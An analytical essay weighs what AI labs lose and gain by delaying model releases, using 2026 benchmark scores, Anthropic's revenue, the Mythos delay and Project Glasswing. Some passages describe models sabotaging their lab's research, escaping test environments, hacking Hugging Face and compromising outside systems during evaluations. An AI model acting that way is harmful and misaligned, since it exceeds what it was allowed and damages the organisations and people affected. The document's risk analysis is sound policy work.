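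In Epoch's June scores, GPT-5.4 Pro, which spends more computing power on each answer than the standard GPT-5.4, kept its lead over other labs for 84 days. The standard version came out on the same day, and Claude Opus 4.7 matched it after 42 days. So half of OpenAI's apparent lead came from selling a slower and more expensive version. That half may partly reflect a real advantage, since a rival needs enough computing power to offer such a product, but it is weak evidence of whose underlying model was better.

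### Separate leads in separate skills

An overall score can understate or overstate a lab's lead in the skill that prompts a delay. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A lab worried about hacking would underestimate its lead over open-weight models by two or three months if it relied on Epoch's four-month figure for general capability, but by at most one month if it used the stricter six-month figure.

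For other skills, the overall score overstates the lead. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came first in the testing platform Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see. On the ECI, the same model was four to five months behind the American frontier.

There is hardly any public measure for comparing labs on AI research, the skill that matters most for the future of the race. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to cross its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and Wright compares this to an announcement by Anthropic earlier the same month. The couple of weeks between the announcements don't show how far apart the labs were in this skill, because each lab sets its own threshold. OpenAI's description also covers only released models, so an unreleased one could have crossed the threshold long before.

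SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, divides the history of language models into three eras, which it calls early scaling, reasoning and agentic. It argues for judging each era by its own benchmarks instead of using a single trend line for all three. At the start of an era, one lab jumps ahead in something new, and the others then close the gap. An index averaged over many older tests will understate this lead at first, because most of its tests measure skills that every leading lab's models already have.

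### Catching up by learning from the leader

The arithmetic so far treats each lab's progress as independent, but a follower may finish sooner because the leader released its model. The follower can train a model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. It can also learn from the release that an approach works, and stop spending money on the alternatives. SemiAnalysis describes it as normal for competitors to identify the key advances after a lab deploys an impressive model, reverse-engineer them and catch up.

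OpenAI kept the reasoning work behind o1 secret for about ten months, by Shlegeris's count, and no other lab released an equal in that time. After o1-mini came out, DeepSeek matched it in only 130 days. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. But the early Q* was probably much weaker than o1, so the ten months don't fairly measure how long rivals would have taken on their own. Rumours about Q* had also spread long before o1's release, and DeepSeek may have been working on reasoning models anyway.

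Labs behave as if rivals learn from them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* predicted that labs would keep their largest models to themselves, partly because others could distill them, and sell only cheaper models that the labs had distilled from the large ones. Labs also have other commercial reasons for secrecy, and their fear of helping rivals is only weak evidence of how much rivals gain.

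Labs also sometimes make the same discovery separately. Shlegeris notes that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. He adds that some companies are good at picking up rumours about their competitors. Holding back a release therefore prevents outsiders from distilling the model, but it blocks only some of the other ways rivals learn.

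To the extent that followers learn from releases, they catch up sooner than they would have alone, so the observed time to match understates both the leader's independent lead and the follower's remaining weakness. Shlegeris thinks that the makers of open-weight models probably relied heavily on distillation, and that their algorithms are further behind than their scores suggest. There is good reason to believe that followers learn from releases, but it is much less clear how many weeks this saves them, which a lab considering a delay needs to know.

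### What the rival would have done

Suppose lab A releases a model on 1 June and lab B releases an equally capable one on 1 July. Two quite different histories could have led to these dates.

| | Lead of zero | Lead of three months |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes its model | 1 May | 1 March |
| B finishes its model | 1 May | 1 June |
| A releases | 1 June | 1 June |
| B releases | 1 July | 1 July |
| Time A holds its model | one month | three months |
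| Time B holds its model | two months | one month |

The releases are one month apart in both histories. If A had released as soon as it finished, B could have released its own model the same day in the history where A had no lead. With a three-month lead, A would have had the capability to itself from March until at least June.

Even someone who knew the true lead could not say what would have happened if A had waited another six weeks, until 13 July. If B had fixed its launch date in advance, it would still have released on 1 July, 12 days before A. If B used June to improve its model by studying A's, then A's delay would have delayed B too, perhaps by the full six weeks. If B had heard in early June that A was holding back, it might have launched at once to be first. B had finished its model by early June in both histories, so any of these outcomes is possible in either.

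Estimates of what a delay sacrifices and achieves should therefore use *L*(*d*), the time B takes to match A if A waits *d* weeks, instead of a single time to match, *L*. Release dates give only *L*(0), the time B took when A did not wait. In the example, *L*(0) is 30 days, and for a six-week wait *L*(*d*) could be anything from a few days to 72 days. The arguments that delay sacrifices nothing or achieves nothing both assume that *L*(*d*) equals *L*(0). That holds if B neither learns from A's release nor times its own launch by it, and there is evidence against both conditions.

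To estimate *L*(*d*), an investigator would need to know when B's internal models first matched A's on the same tests. B's launch plans from before A's release would show whether B changed its date in response. Records of B's training data and research decisions would show how much B had taken from A's model. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a lab can share some of this information with outsiders, but measuring a lead requires comparable data from two labs. Each would have to give the investigator the information it most wants to keep from the other.

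Such records would still describe only what happened when A released. The best evidence about what happens when a lab waits would come from comparing delays unrelated to the state of the race with similar launches that went ahead on time. The delay that US officials imposed on GPT-5.6 is the closest example, since OpenAI did not choose it. But the officials acted because of the model's capabilities, and rivals with similar models had reason to expect the same treatment, so their behaviour in those weeks may not show how they would respond to a lab that held back alone.

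## What a lab loses by waiting

The argument that a short delay costs a lab nothing assumes that a few weeks of being first are worth little. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued the opposite in June 2026, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Ball said that labs spend enormous sums training frontier models and earn back a significant part of the money in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. He concluded that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which a model can pay for itself. Ball had an interest in the question, since he was joining OpenAI at about this time (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

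Ball says the window ends when competition emerges, so he clearly means that a rival's launch closes it. Each week of waiting then removes 8% of a 13-week window, which is the median time to match under the strict rule, or 14% of a seven-week one. If the window instead ran for a fixed time from the model's own launch, waiting would only postpone the income.

Ball was arguing against government limits on releases, which by then had affected both Anthropic and OpenAI. His argument is stronger against a lab that waits alone, because a limit on all the leading labs delays their launches together and does little to shorten anyone's window except in competition with foreign labs. He also argued that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies that a government approves. This point about market size applies to releases to selected users, which can lose most of a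 model's sales even if they begin on time.

### Two labs taking turns

Suppose labs A and B are equally good. Each releases a model every 14 weeks, seven weeks after the other, and each new model beats the last. Each lab then holds first place for seven weeks at a time, or half the time overall. If the best available score rises by 15 ECI points a year, each launch raises it by about two points.

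Now suppose A holds every model for an extra three weeks while B keeps to its dates. A's model still takes first place when it comes out, but B's next one arrives after four weeks instead of seven, so A leads only 29% of the time. Yet A falls only slightly behind its former schedule. In each 14-week cycle, it sells its old model, which is four points weaker, for three more weeks than before, which lowers the score of its best public model by 0.9 points on average.

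| Extra wait before each of A's launches | Weeks A leads in every 14 | Share of time A is first | Average shortfall against A's old schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 50% | 0 points |
| 1 week | 6 | 43% | 0.3 points |
| 3 weeks | 4 | 29% | 0.9 points |
| 5 weeks | 2 | 14% | 1.4 points |
| 7 weeks | 0 | 0% | 2.0 points |

If A waits seven weeks, it launches on the same day as a newer and better model from B and never leads, though its average shortfall is only two points. That is smaller than Epoch's uncertainty about a single model's score.

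Whether A's revenue falls as steeply depends on its customers. If they all buy whichever model is best that week, A loses three sevenths of its sales by waiting three weeks. If they consider how much better one model is than another, A loses only the sales it would lose from a 0.9-point drop in quality. Under the index's original conversion to task length, 0.9 points is the difference between handling a one-hour task and one of about 68 minutes, and many customers would not change supplier over that.

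The example also assumes that A is late every time. If A waits three weeks once and then returns to its schedule, it is first for 23 weeks of that year instead of 26. If it waits three weeks before every launch, it is first for about 15. A lab can return to its schedule only if work on the next model continues during the wait, as it does when the lab delays only the release. If A instead stops all development for three weeks and never makes up the time, every later model is three weeks late, and A loses as much time in first place as if it had waited three weeks before every release. A second pause makes A six weeks late, and after a third it is never first. Real pauses are usually milder because they stop only part of the work. Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days suggests that a narrow pause may delay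 launches by much less than its own length.

B may also change its dates. If A waits *d* weeks before each launch and B waits *r* weeks, A's share of the time in first place is

(7 − *d* + *r*) / 14

for as long as this lies between 0 and 1. When B also waits three weeks, A is back at 50%, and its only loss is that B's previous model stayed first for three extra weeks at the changeover. When B responds to A's three-week wait by launching a week early, A's share drops to 21%. The costless argument treats the rival's date as fixed, but the result is more sensitive to *r* than to almost anything A knows when it decides to wait.

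Real labs do not strictly take turns, and a lab that is already first can sometimes wait without losing its place. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, when its own GPT-5.3 Codex already led. On Epoch's June scores, no other lab matched GPT-5.3 Codex until 16 April. If the other labs' release dates had stayed the same, OpenAI could have held GPT-5.4 Pro for six weeks and stayed first, or for 12 weeks on the September scores. It would still have lost any extra sales from the better model, but Ball's window would not have closed during the wait.

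### Does first place bring in the money?

Anthropic's revenue is a rough check on how much first place matters. OpenAI's models led Epoch's index from December 2025 until Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Anthropic took in $4.8 billion in the first quarter, according to Smalera's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Its S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). That leaves about $11.5 billion for the second quarter, more than double the first, even though Anthropic was behind on the index for most of that quarter.

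Over the summer, by contrast, Anthropic's growth slowed, even though Fable 5 was still first on the index on 1 September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter, and calls this disappointing by the company's standards. He blames a period of weaker model quality in practice: people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Some people also blame the season.

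Two quarters at one company in a fast-growing market can't settle whether revenue follows first place on a general index, but they make it hard to believe. Customers seem to care more about price, terms and how well a model does their own work. Anthropic may well have been first on that last measure in the spring. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, cites independent tests in which Claude Opus 4.8 led at every level of difficulty on a programming benchmark, and most of the company's growth came from programmers.

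So a lab can expect to lose less than the table suggests if the model it delays is only slightly better overall, and more if the model would have put it first in the skill its customers pay for. A lab that falls out of favour in this market may still grow, but more slowly. Anthropic's sales grew by less than 50% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second.

### Customers who stay

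Waiting costs a lab far more if the customers it wins while in first place stay after a rival overtakes it. Suppose a lab that launches on time leads for seven weeks, and each week it gains new customers who together pay $10 million a week. If they all leave when the rival takes over, the first week's customers pay for seven weeks, the second week's for six, and so on, for a total of $280 million. A three-week delay shortens the lead to four weeks and cuts the total to $100 million, a loss of $180 million. If every customer instead stays for a year, the lab earns $3.64 billion by launching on time and $2.08 billion by launching late, so the delay costs $1.56 billion, nearly nine times as much.

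PitchBook argues that customers will not drop Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, because a rival's model scores better. Many have built it into the automated systems that test and publish their software, and into their regulatory compliance procedures. PitchBook puts Claude Code's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion a year and its share of the business coding market at 54%. It also estimates Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend 40% more in total, even after accounting for those who left or cut back.

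This is weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks. Net revenue retention combines the revenue lost when customers leave with the extra revenue from customers who spend more, so a company can score 140% while losing many customers. Customers may also have stayed because Claude was still the best model for their purposes, in which case they might leave when it isn't. PitchBook also estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months, far longer than the release record supports. If its analysts overestimate how long a technical lead lasts, they may be attributing some revenue to habit when it depends on the next model being good.

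Customer loyalty can also reduce what a lab loses by waiting. A lab that already has many customers keeps most of them while it waits, just as its rivals keep theirs. It loses newcomers and customers who are choosing a supplier for a new project. An established lab in a slow market could therefore wait without losing much. But in a market where the leading companies' revenue can double in a quarter, many customers are still choosing a supplier in any given month, and a lab trying to enter the market has hardly any loyal customers.

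Delays that affected only some countries could show how much of this loss is permanent. When Claude 3 Opus was the top-ranked model in 2024, people in the EU waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web app, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. Developers in both places got access on the same day. If European consumers still used Claude less than Americans a year later, and European developers did not, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much consumer use was lost to the delay. GovAI did not measure lost customers. It found that such delays have become less common, and suggests this may be because regulation is clearer and because labs have more incentive to release widely now that they are commercial businesses.

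### Investors, staff and influence

A short release delay is unlikely to leave a leading lab short of money. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account, and took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. Even if a six-week delay wiped out all its revenue, it would lose about $8 billion, or 6% of its reserves. The actual loss would be far smaller, because the lab would keep selling its older models.

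Investors' expectations are a bigger worry. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can pay for this only if it keeps growing quickly or keeps raising money, and both depend on people believing its next models will sell. Before the filing became public, an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to check whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. Investors may take each delay as a sign of more to come, though there is no good measurement of whether they do. If so, the company's market value could fall by many times the amount of the lost sales.

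Anthropic's shareholders would find it difficult to forbid a delay. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is legally required to balance their financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Other labs may have less protection from shareholder pressure.

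The same document gives a mixed picture of what safety delays cost. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will not pace development on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Five days before the filing, Amodei had publicly listed nine safety decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. But he was answering a critic from an AI safety group, whereas a company selling shares has reason to make such sacrifices sound small. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic did postpone its next pretraining run, without waiting for its rivals.

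Anthropic also warned investors that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to accidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident. An estimate of what a lab loses by waiting should subtract the losses from accidents that waiting prevents. But Anthropic also thinks it could suffer from an accident at another lab, and its own caution does little to prevent that. Companies write risk factors with lawsuits in mind and list what might go wrong, so these warnings don't show how likely or how large the losses are.

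A delay could make staff more or less likely to stay. Anthropic lists the loss of key employees among its risks, and ambitious researchers may prefer a lab that is winning. Other researchers join a lab because it is careful. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had joined because of its reputation for safety. He described the safety work as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. A lab can delay a release without slowing its research, so a delay gives ambitious researchers little reason to leave, and it might have kept someone like Coxon.

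A lab that waits also goes without information from users, who try things that testers did not think of and can find faults quickly. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 once it was public, and according to Fortune (2026), Amazon triggered the government's action against the model three days after launch. Some of what a lab learns from users would help make the model safer, so a long wait with no outside access can partly defeat its own purpose. Releasing the model to selected users recovers some of this information, though a few dozen security firms will not use the model in as many ways as the public does.

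Amodei's main argument for staying in front is that it gives Anthropic influence. He calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which it raises standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that he says this works only from the frontier. That may be a good reason not to fall a year behind, but it is a poor reason to avoid a three-week delay, since legislators and rival labs are unlikely to stop listening to a company because its best model scores one ECI point lower than it might have. Being at the frontier also doesn't guarantee influence. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to permit all lawful uses of them, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

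### When research stops as well

A late release alone can cause all the losses described so far. Limiting internal use or pausing development adds others, which may be larger. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Claude already writes most of the company's code, and Nolan reports that it increasingly does the research too. If a lab stops its researchers from using its best model, it slows work on every current product and delays models it has not yet begun to train.

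This loss can also compound. Suppose two labs start level and each gets faster as its models improve. A lab that stops for three weeks resumes with a weaker research tool than its rival's, so it progresses more slowly and the three-week gap widens. How much it widens depends on how much AI speeds up research, which is still uncertain. If the effect is strong, there is no obvious limit to how far behind even a short pause could leave a lab. Delaying a release avoids most of this problem, provided the lab does not need the new model's income to pay for research.

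A development pause saves some money because the lab uses less computing power for training, but it saves less if the lab has signed long contracts for that computing power. Smalera describes a contract under which Anthropic reportedly pays xAI $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $300 million a week, whether or not it trains anything. During a pause, Anthropic could use the computers for safety research or for serving customers.

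### The four-month wait for Mythos

Anthropic's longest recent delay shows how these losses combine. Amodei says the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release one generally until June, when it had better safeguards against their use for hacking. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote in the post that Constantin describes.

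OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scored within a point of Fable 5. If Anthropic's models were already as good as Fable 5 in February, the company gave up eight to twelve weeks in which it would have been clearly first. From late April until 9 June, it had an equal model that most customers could not buy. The wait therefore lasted longer than OpenAI took to catch up, so the argument that a lab loses nothing by waiting does not apply. However, the February versions may have been weaker than the model Anthropic eventually released, in which case it gave up less.

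Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter while its best model, Mythos, was off the market. It might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale. Accounts don't record the sales a company lost by waiting, so even a very expensive delay can coincide with a record quarter.

### The June withdrawal

The closest thing to an experiment came three days after the wait for Mythos ended. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic concluded it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It apologised to customers, who could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and the company's other models. The government lifted its restrictions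 on 30 June, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government chose the date of the withdrawal, so the timing was not a response to Anthropic's sales or a rival's plans. The consequences are therefore better evidence of what a lab loses by waiting than those of a delay that a lab schedules for a convenient moment.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | At an annual rate |
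|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.8 billion | $19 billion |
| 9 June, when Fable 5 launched | | above $47 billion |
| Second quarter | about $11.5 billion | $46 billion |
| July | | about $65 billion |
| Third quarter | $16.8 billion | $67 billion |

The June rate comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. The July rate follows from a remark in the Morningstar interview that a $2 trillion valuation would be about 31 times July's annualised revenue. Companies calculate annualised revenue in different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little.

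The withdrawal has had no visible effect on these figures. All but the last few hours of it fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic took in about 5% more than the $10.9 billion it had forecast around the start of June. Its annualized revenue rose by more than a third between early June and July. The slowdown came in August and September, when Fable 5 was back on sale and rivals had released strong models.

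A real loss could still be hidden in the quarter's revenue. At $47 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $2.4 billion from all its products in 19 days. Most of those products stayed on sale, so the direct loss was only the extra revenue that the two missing models would have brought in. If they would have raised sales by 10%, the loss was about $240 million, which is 2% of the quarter's revenue and far too little to see in a company growing this fast. Anthropic has published no figure. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) shows that Anthropic's warning of "material revenue losses" refers to the events of February, when the president told agencies to stop using Claude and the Pentagon declared the company a security risk. Anthropic's only warning about the June withdrawal was that similar orders could seriously harm its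 reputation.

Commentators at the time expected worse. Fortune's article on the dispute suggested that foreign customers might move to suppliers in their own countries, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order. Because of the ban, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's post-listing value from $750 billion to $627 billion, though its median estimate rose slightly for unrelated reasons. So the forecasters thought the ban made a bad outcome more likely but had little effect on the most probable one. By the time of the Morningstar interview, Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a $2 trillion valuation.

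A withdrawal like this should hurt more than a voluntary delay. Customers had begun to use Fable 5 and then lost it, which Ball said was the first time users had ever gone backwards in capability. A lab that delays a launch takes nothing away from its customers, and few of them will know about the delay if the lab keeps quiet. Customers also could not tell how long the ban would last. FutureSearch's median forecast for Fable 5's return was 22 July, but its range ran to the end of January 2027. A lab that chooses to wait can announce a date and prepare its customers for it. The order also cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models, which a release delay does not do.

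Other features of the episode meant that it did less harm to Anthropic than a voluntary delay would have. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so probably few businesses depended on it yet. Customers could blame the government, whereas they might hold a voluntary delay against the lab. A ban on national security grounds may even have been good advertising for the model. Most importantly, Anthropic's closest rival was not free to take advantage. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request while Fable 5 was off the market or shortly after it returned. This matches the case in the alternating example where both labs wait and neither loses much time in first place. A lab that holds back alone should expect to lose more customers than Anthropic did in June if its rival has a model ready.

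## What protection a few weeks of waiting buys

Whether a lab gains anything in return for these losses depends on the danger it wants to prevent. Waiting achieves little if the danger comes from a capability being available from any lab. This is roughly the case with criminals who want help with hacking, since they will use any model that provides it. Waiting can still help when the danger is that a model will sabotage the company that built it, because a rival's launch doesn't fix that fault. The lab can also use the wait for work that protects people from other labs' models.

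### Misuse by outsiders

Suppose a new model would help criminals break into computers, and the extra break-ins would do harm worth *h* each week. Criminals can choose their supplier, so they will go to whichever lab has the weakest safeguards. If one lab holds its model back for *d* weeks, and a rival releases an equally capable and no better protected model after *L* weeks, then

exposure avoided = *h* × min(*d*, *L*)

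This is the earlier formula for the benefit of waiting, but with a stricter meaning for *L*. The protection ends only when a rival releases a model that is as good at the dangerous task and as easy to misuse. Times to match calculated from release dates ignore safeguards, so the protection may last longer than those times.

Suppose *h* is $20 million a week and the lab waits six weeks. If an equally capable model without protections appears after two weeks, the wait avoids $40 million of harm, and the last four weeks avoid no more. If such a model takes 26 weeks to appear, the wait avoids $120 million.

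Both figures assume that the lab releases the same model it could have released at the start. But a lab that delays for safety usually intends to change something. Suppose it spends the six weeks building safeguards that stop 90% of misuse. After launch, its model then does $2 million of harm a week instead of $20 million, and this reduction lasts until someone releases an equally capable model without such safeguards.

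| What the lab releases after six weeks | Harm avoided if an unprotected equal appears after 2 weeks | Harm avoided if it appears after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | $40 million | $120 million |
| A model whose safeguards stop 90% of misuse | $40 million | $480 million |

A six-week wait can therefore give half a year of protection if every other lab with an equal model also protects its own. The length of protection depends on how soon the least careful lab catches up, and that lab may be well behind the nearest rival. In hacking skills, open-weight models have recently been six to seven months behind closed ones, which is closer to the right-hand column than to the left.

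Criminals need time to learn a new tool, so less harm may occur in the first weeks after a launch than in later weeks. If so, a short wait would prevent less harm than the amount calculated with the formula.

### Faults in the lab's own system

Suppose a lab's model has a hidden fault that could lead it to sabotage the lab's research or break out of its test environment. Suppose also that the hazard, the chance of a catastrophe in a given week if none has happened yet, is 0.1%. Over a year of use, the total risk is about 5%. If the lab finds and repairs the fault before using the model, it removes nearly all of that risk, whether its rival is two weeks or two years behind.

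The rival's model may also have a fault. With two such labs, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is nearly 10%. A repair at one lab roughly halves that, to about 5%, even if the rival releases its model unrepaired.

The lab has to delay whichever use of the model creates the hazard. A six-week release delay does not reduce the hazard inside the company if staff keep using the faulty model every day. Stopping internal use for six weeks removes that hazard for those weeks, but it returns when use resumes if nobody has found the fault.

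Release dates mattered little in the break-ins that OpenAI revealed in July. According to Epoch AI (2026), the released model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one together exploited at least three previously unknown flaws to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was already withholding the stronger model from the public, but that did not prevent the attack. Anthropic then reported that its own models had compromised outside companies' systems several times during evaluations, though it said the models had not found or exploited any complex flaws.

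In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says of misaligned models that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects such models to do damage during training or internal testing. Public release is still an important barrier for misuse. If he is right about misaligned models, a lab that uses a release delay for extra testing may increase the danger from them unless it also improves the isolation of its test environments.

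### Work that outlasts the wait

Once a software company has repaired a flaw, attackers cannot use it, whichever model they have. In the earlier case where an unprotected rival appears after two weeks, the wait itself avoids only $40 million in harm. If defenders with early access use those weeks to repair flaws that account for 10% of the expected harm, and those flaws would otherwise have stayed open for another year, the repairs save $2 million a week, or $104 million over the year, which is more than the wait saved.

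Only some repairs count towards this figure. If the lab had released the model to everyone at once, defenders would have had it too and would have repaired many of the same flaws a little later. The benefit of the head start is preventing the harm that attackers would have done in between.

Safeguards can also carry over from one model to the next, and sometimes from one lab to another. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reviewed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. It said the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic activated these protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, has kept improving them, and says some other companies now have similar classifiers. Anthropic is assessing its own policy,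 and the other companies might have built classifiers anyway, but Anthropic did not have to build safeguards for its later models from scratch.

### Project Glasswing

The best evidence that delay is not futile comes from the months in which Anthropic kept its Mythos models from the public. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 7 April that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven partners (including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software would use the model to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

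*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy think tank IAPS, calls this a "differential access program", meaning that defenders get the capability before potential attackers do. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers had repaired both before Anthropic published the details.

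According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. The clearest example of completed work is from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. That was more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had caught two versions earlier.

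Public disclosures of vulnerabilities also rose. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 disclosures of high or critical severity in June by 21 major software and hardware organisations, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI later revised the June figure to about 1,550 and the old record from 440 to 490, which makes the increase just over threefold. July's total was about 2,500, five times the old record.

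### When rivals reached a similar level

A head start does little for defenders if attackers get an equal tool the next day. Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just 16 days after the Mythos announcement. Britain's AI Security Institute then ran both models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which no model before Mythos had completed. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three, and that the defenders' head start was shrinking faster than expected.

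That comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one score and found the same pattern. The early version of Mythos scored very close to GPT-5.5. The April version, which Glasswing's partners used, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. By these figures, OpenAI was still four or five months of normal progress behind, though the uncertainty ranges overlap (three to 13 months for Mythos, one to five for GPT-5.5).

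Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack. Few test whether a model can find flaws, and GPT-5.5 may have been much closer on that skill. So a rival matched an early version of Mythos within 16 days and perhaps matched the April version at finding flaws, but it probably did not match the April version at exploiting them.

GPT-5.5 also reduced the protection less than one would expect from its release date. OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version and gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders. Guardrails can fail, so the public release may have created some exposure, but attackers could not simply switch to an equally capable model without guardrails. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them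 without safeguards against misuse. For misuse, then, the *L* that mattered in April was probably several months rather than 16 days.

Disclosures were already rising when Anthropic released Fable 5, nine weeks after the announcement. Epoch found that the 21 organisations' serious disclosures were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

### What the disclosure count does not prove

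The count is based on publication dates, and a company may publish a flaw weeks or months after finding it. Some of the flaws published in June may have been found in March, and many found in May were probably still unpublished in July.

The increase may also be due as much to funding as to Mythos. Glasswing paid for an enormous search, and OpenAI supported a similar one, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch cites a startup, AISLE, which says that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. If those tools were nearly as good, some of the benefit came from organising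 and funding the search, which a lab can do without holding back a model.

A comparison with organisations outside the 21 helps a little. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) covers every organisation that reports flaws, and its monthly total of serious flaws rose by 1,199, from 2,926 in March to 4,125 in June. The 21 organisations' June total was at least 1,060 higher than in any month before the announcement, so they account for most of the increase. Several of them, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and NVIDIA, were Glasswing partners, as one would expect if early access made the difference. But these companies are also among the richest in the industry, and could have expanded their searches sooner than others even without early access.

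The total for all organisations then rose to 8,492 in October, nearly three times the March figure. This suggests that many defenders still had plenty to find and did not find it until summer or autumn. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced tools. A small programme makes most of them wait along with the attackers, which counts against the benefit of the delay.

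Repairing flaws also takes much longer than finding them. By 22 May, Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). Reviewers had confirmed 1,726 of them, and the projects had patched 97. Even after a patch comes out, users remain exposed until they install it, and attackers can learn where to look from the published description.

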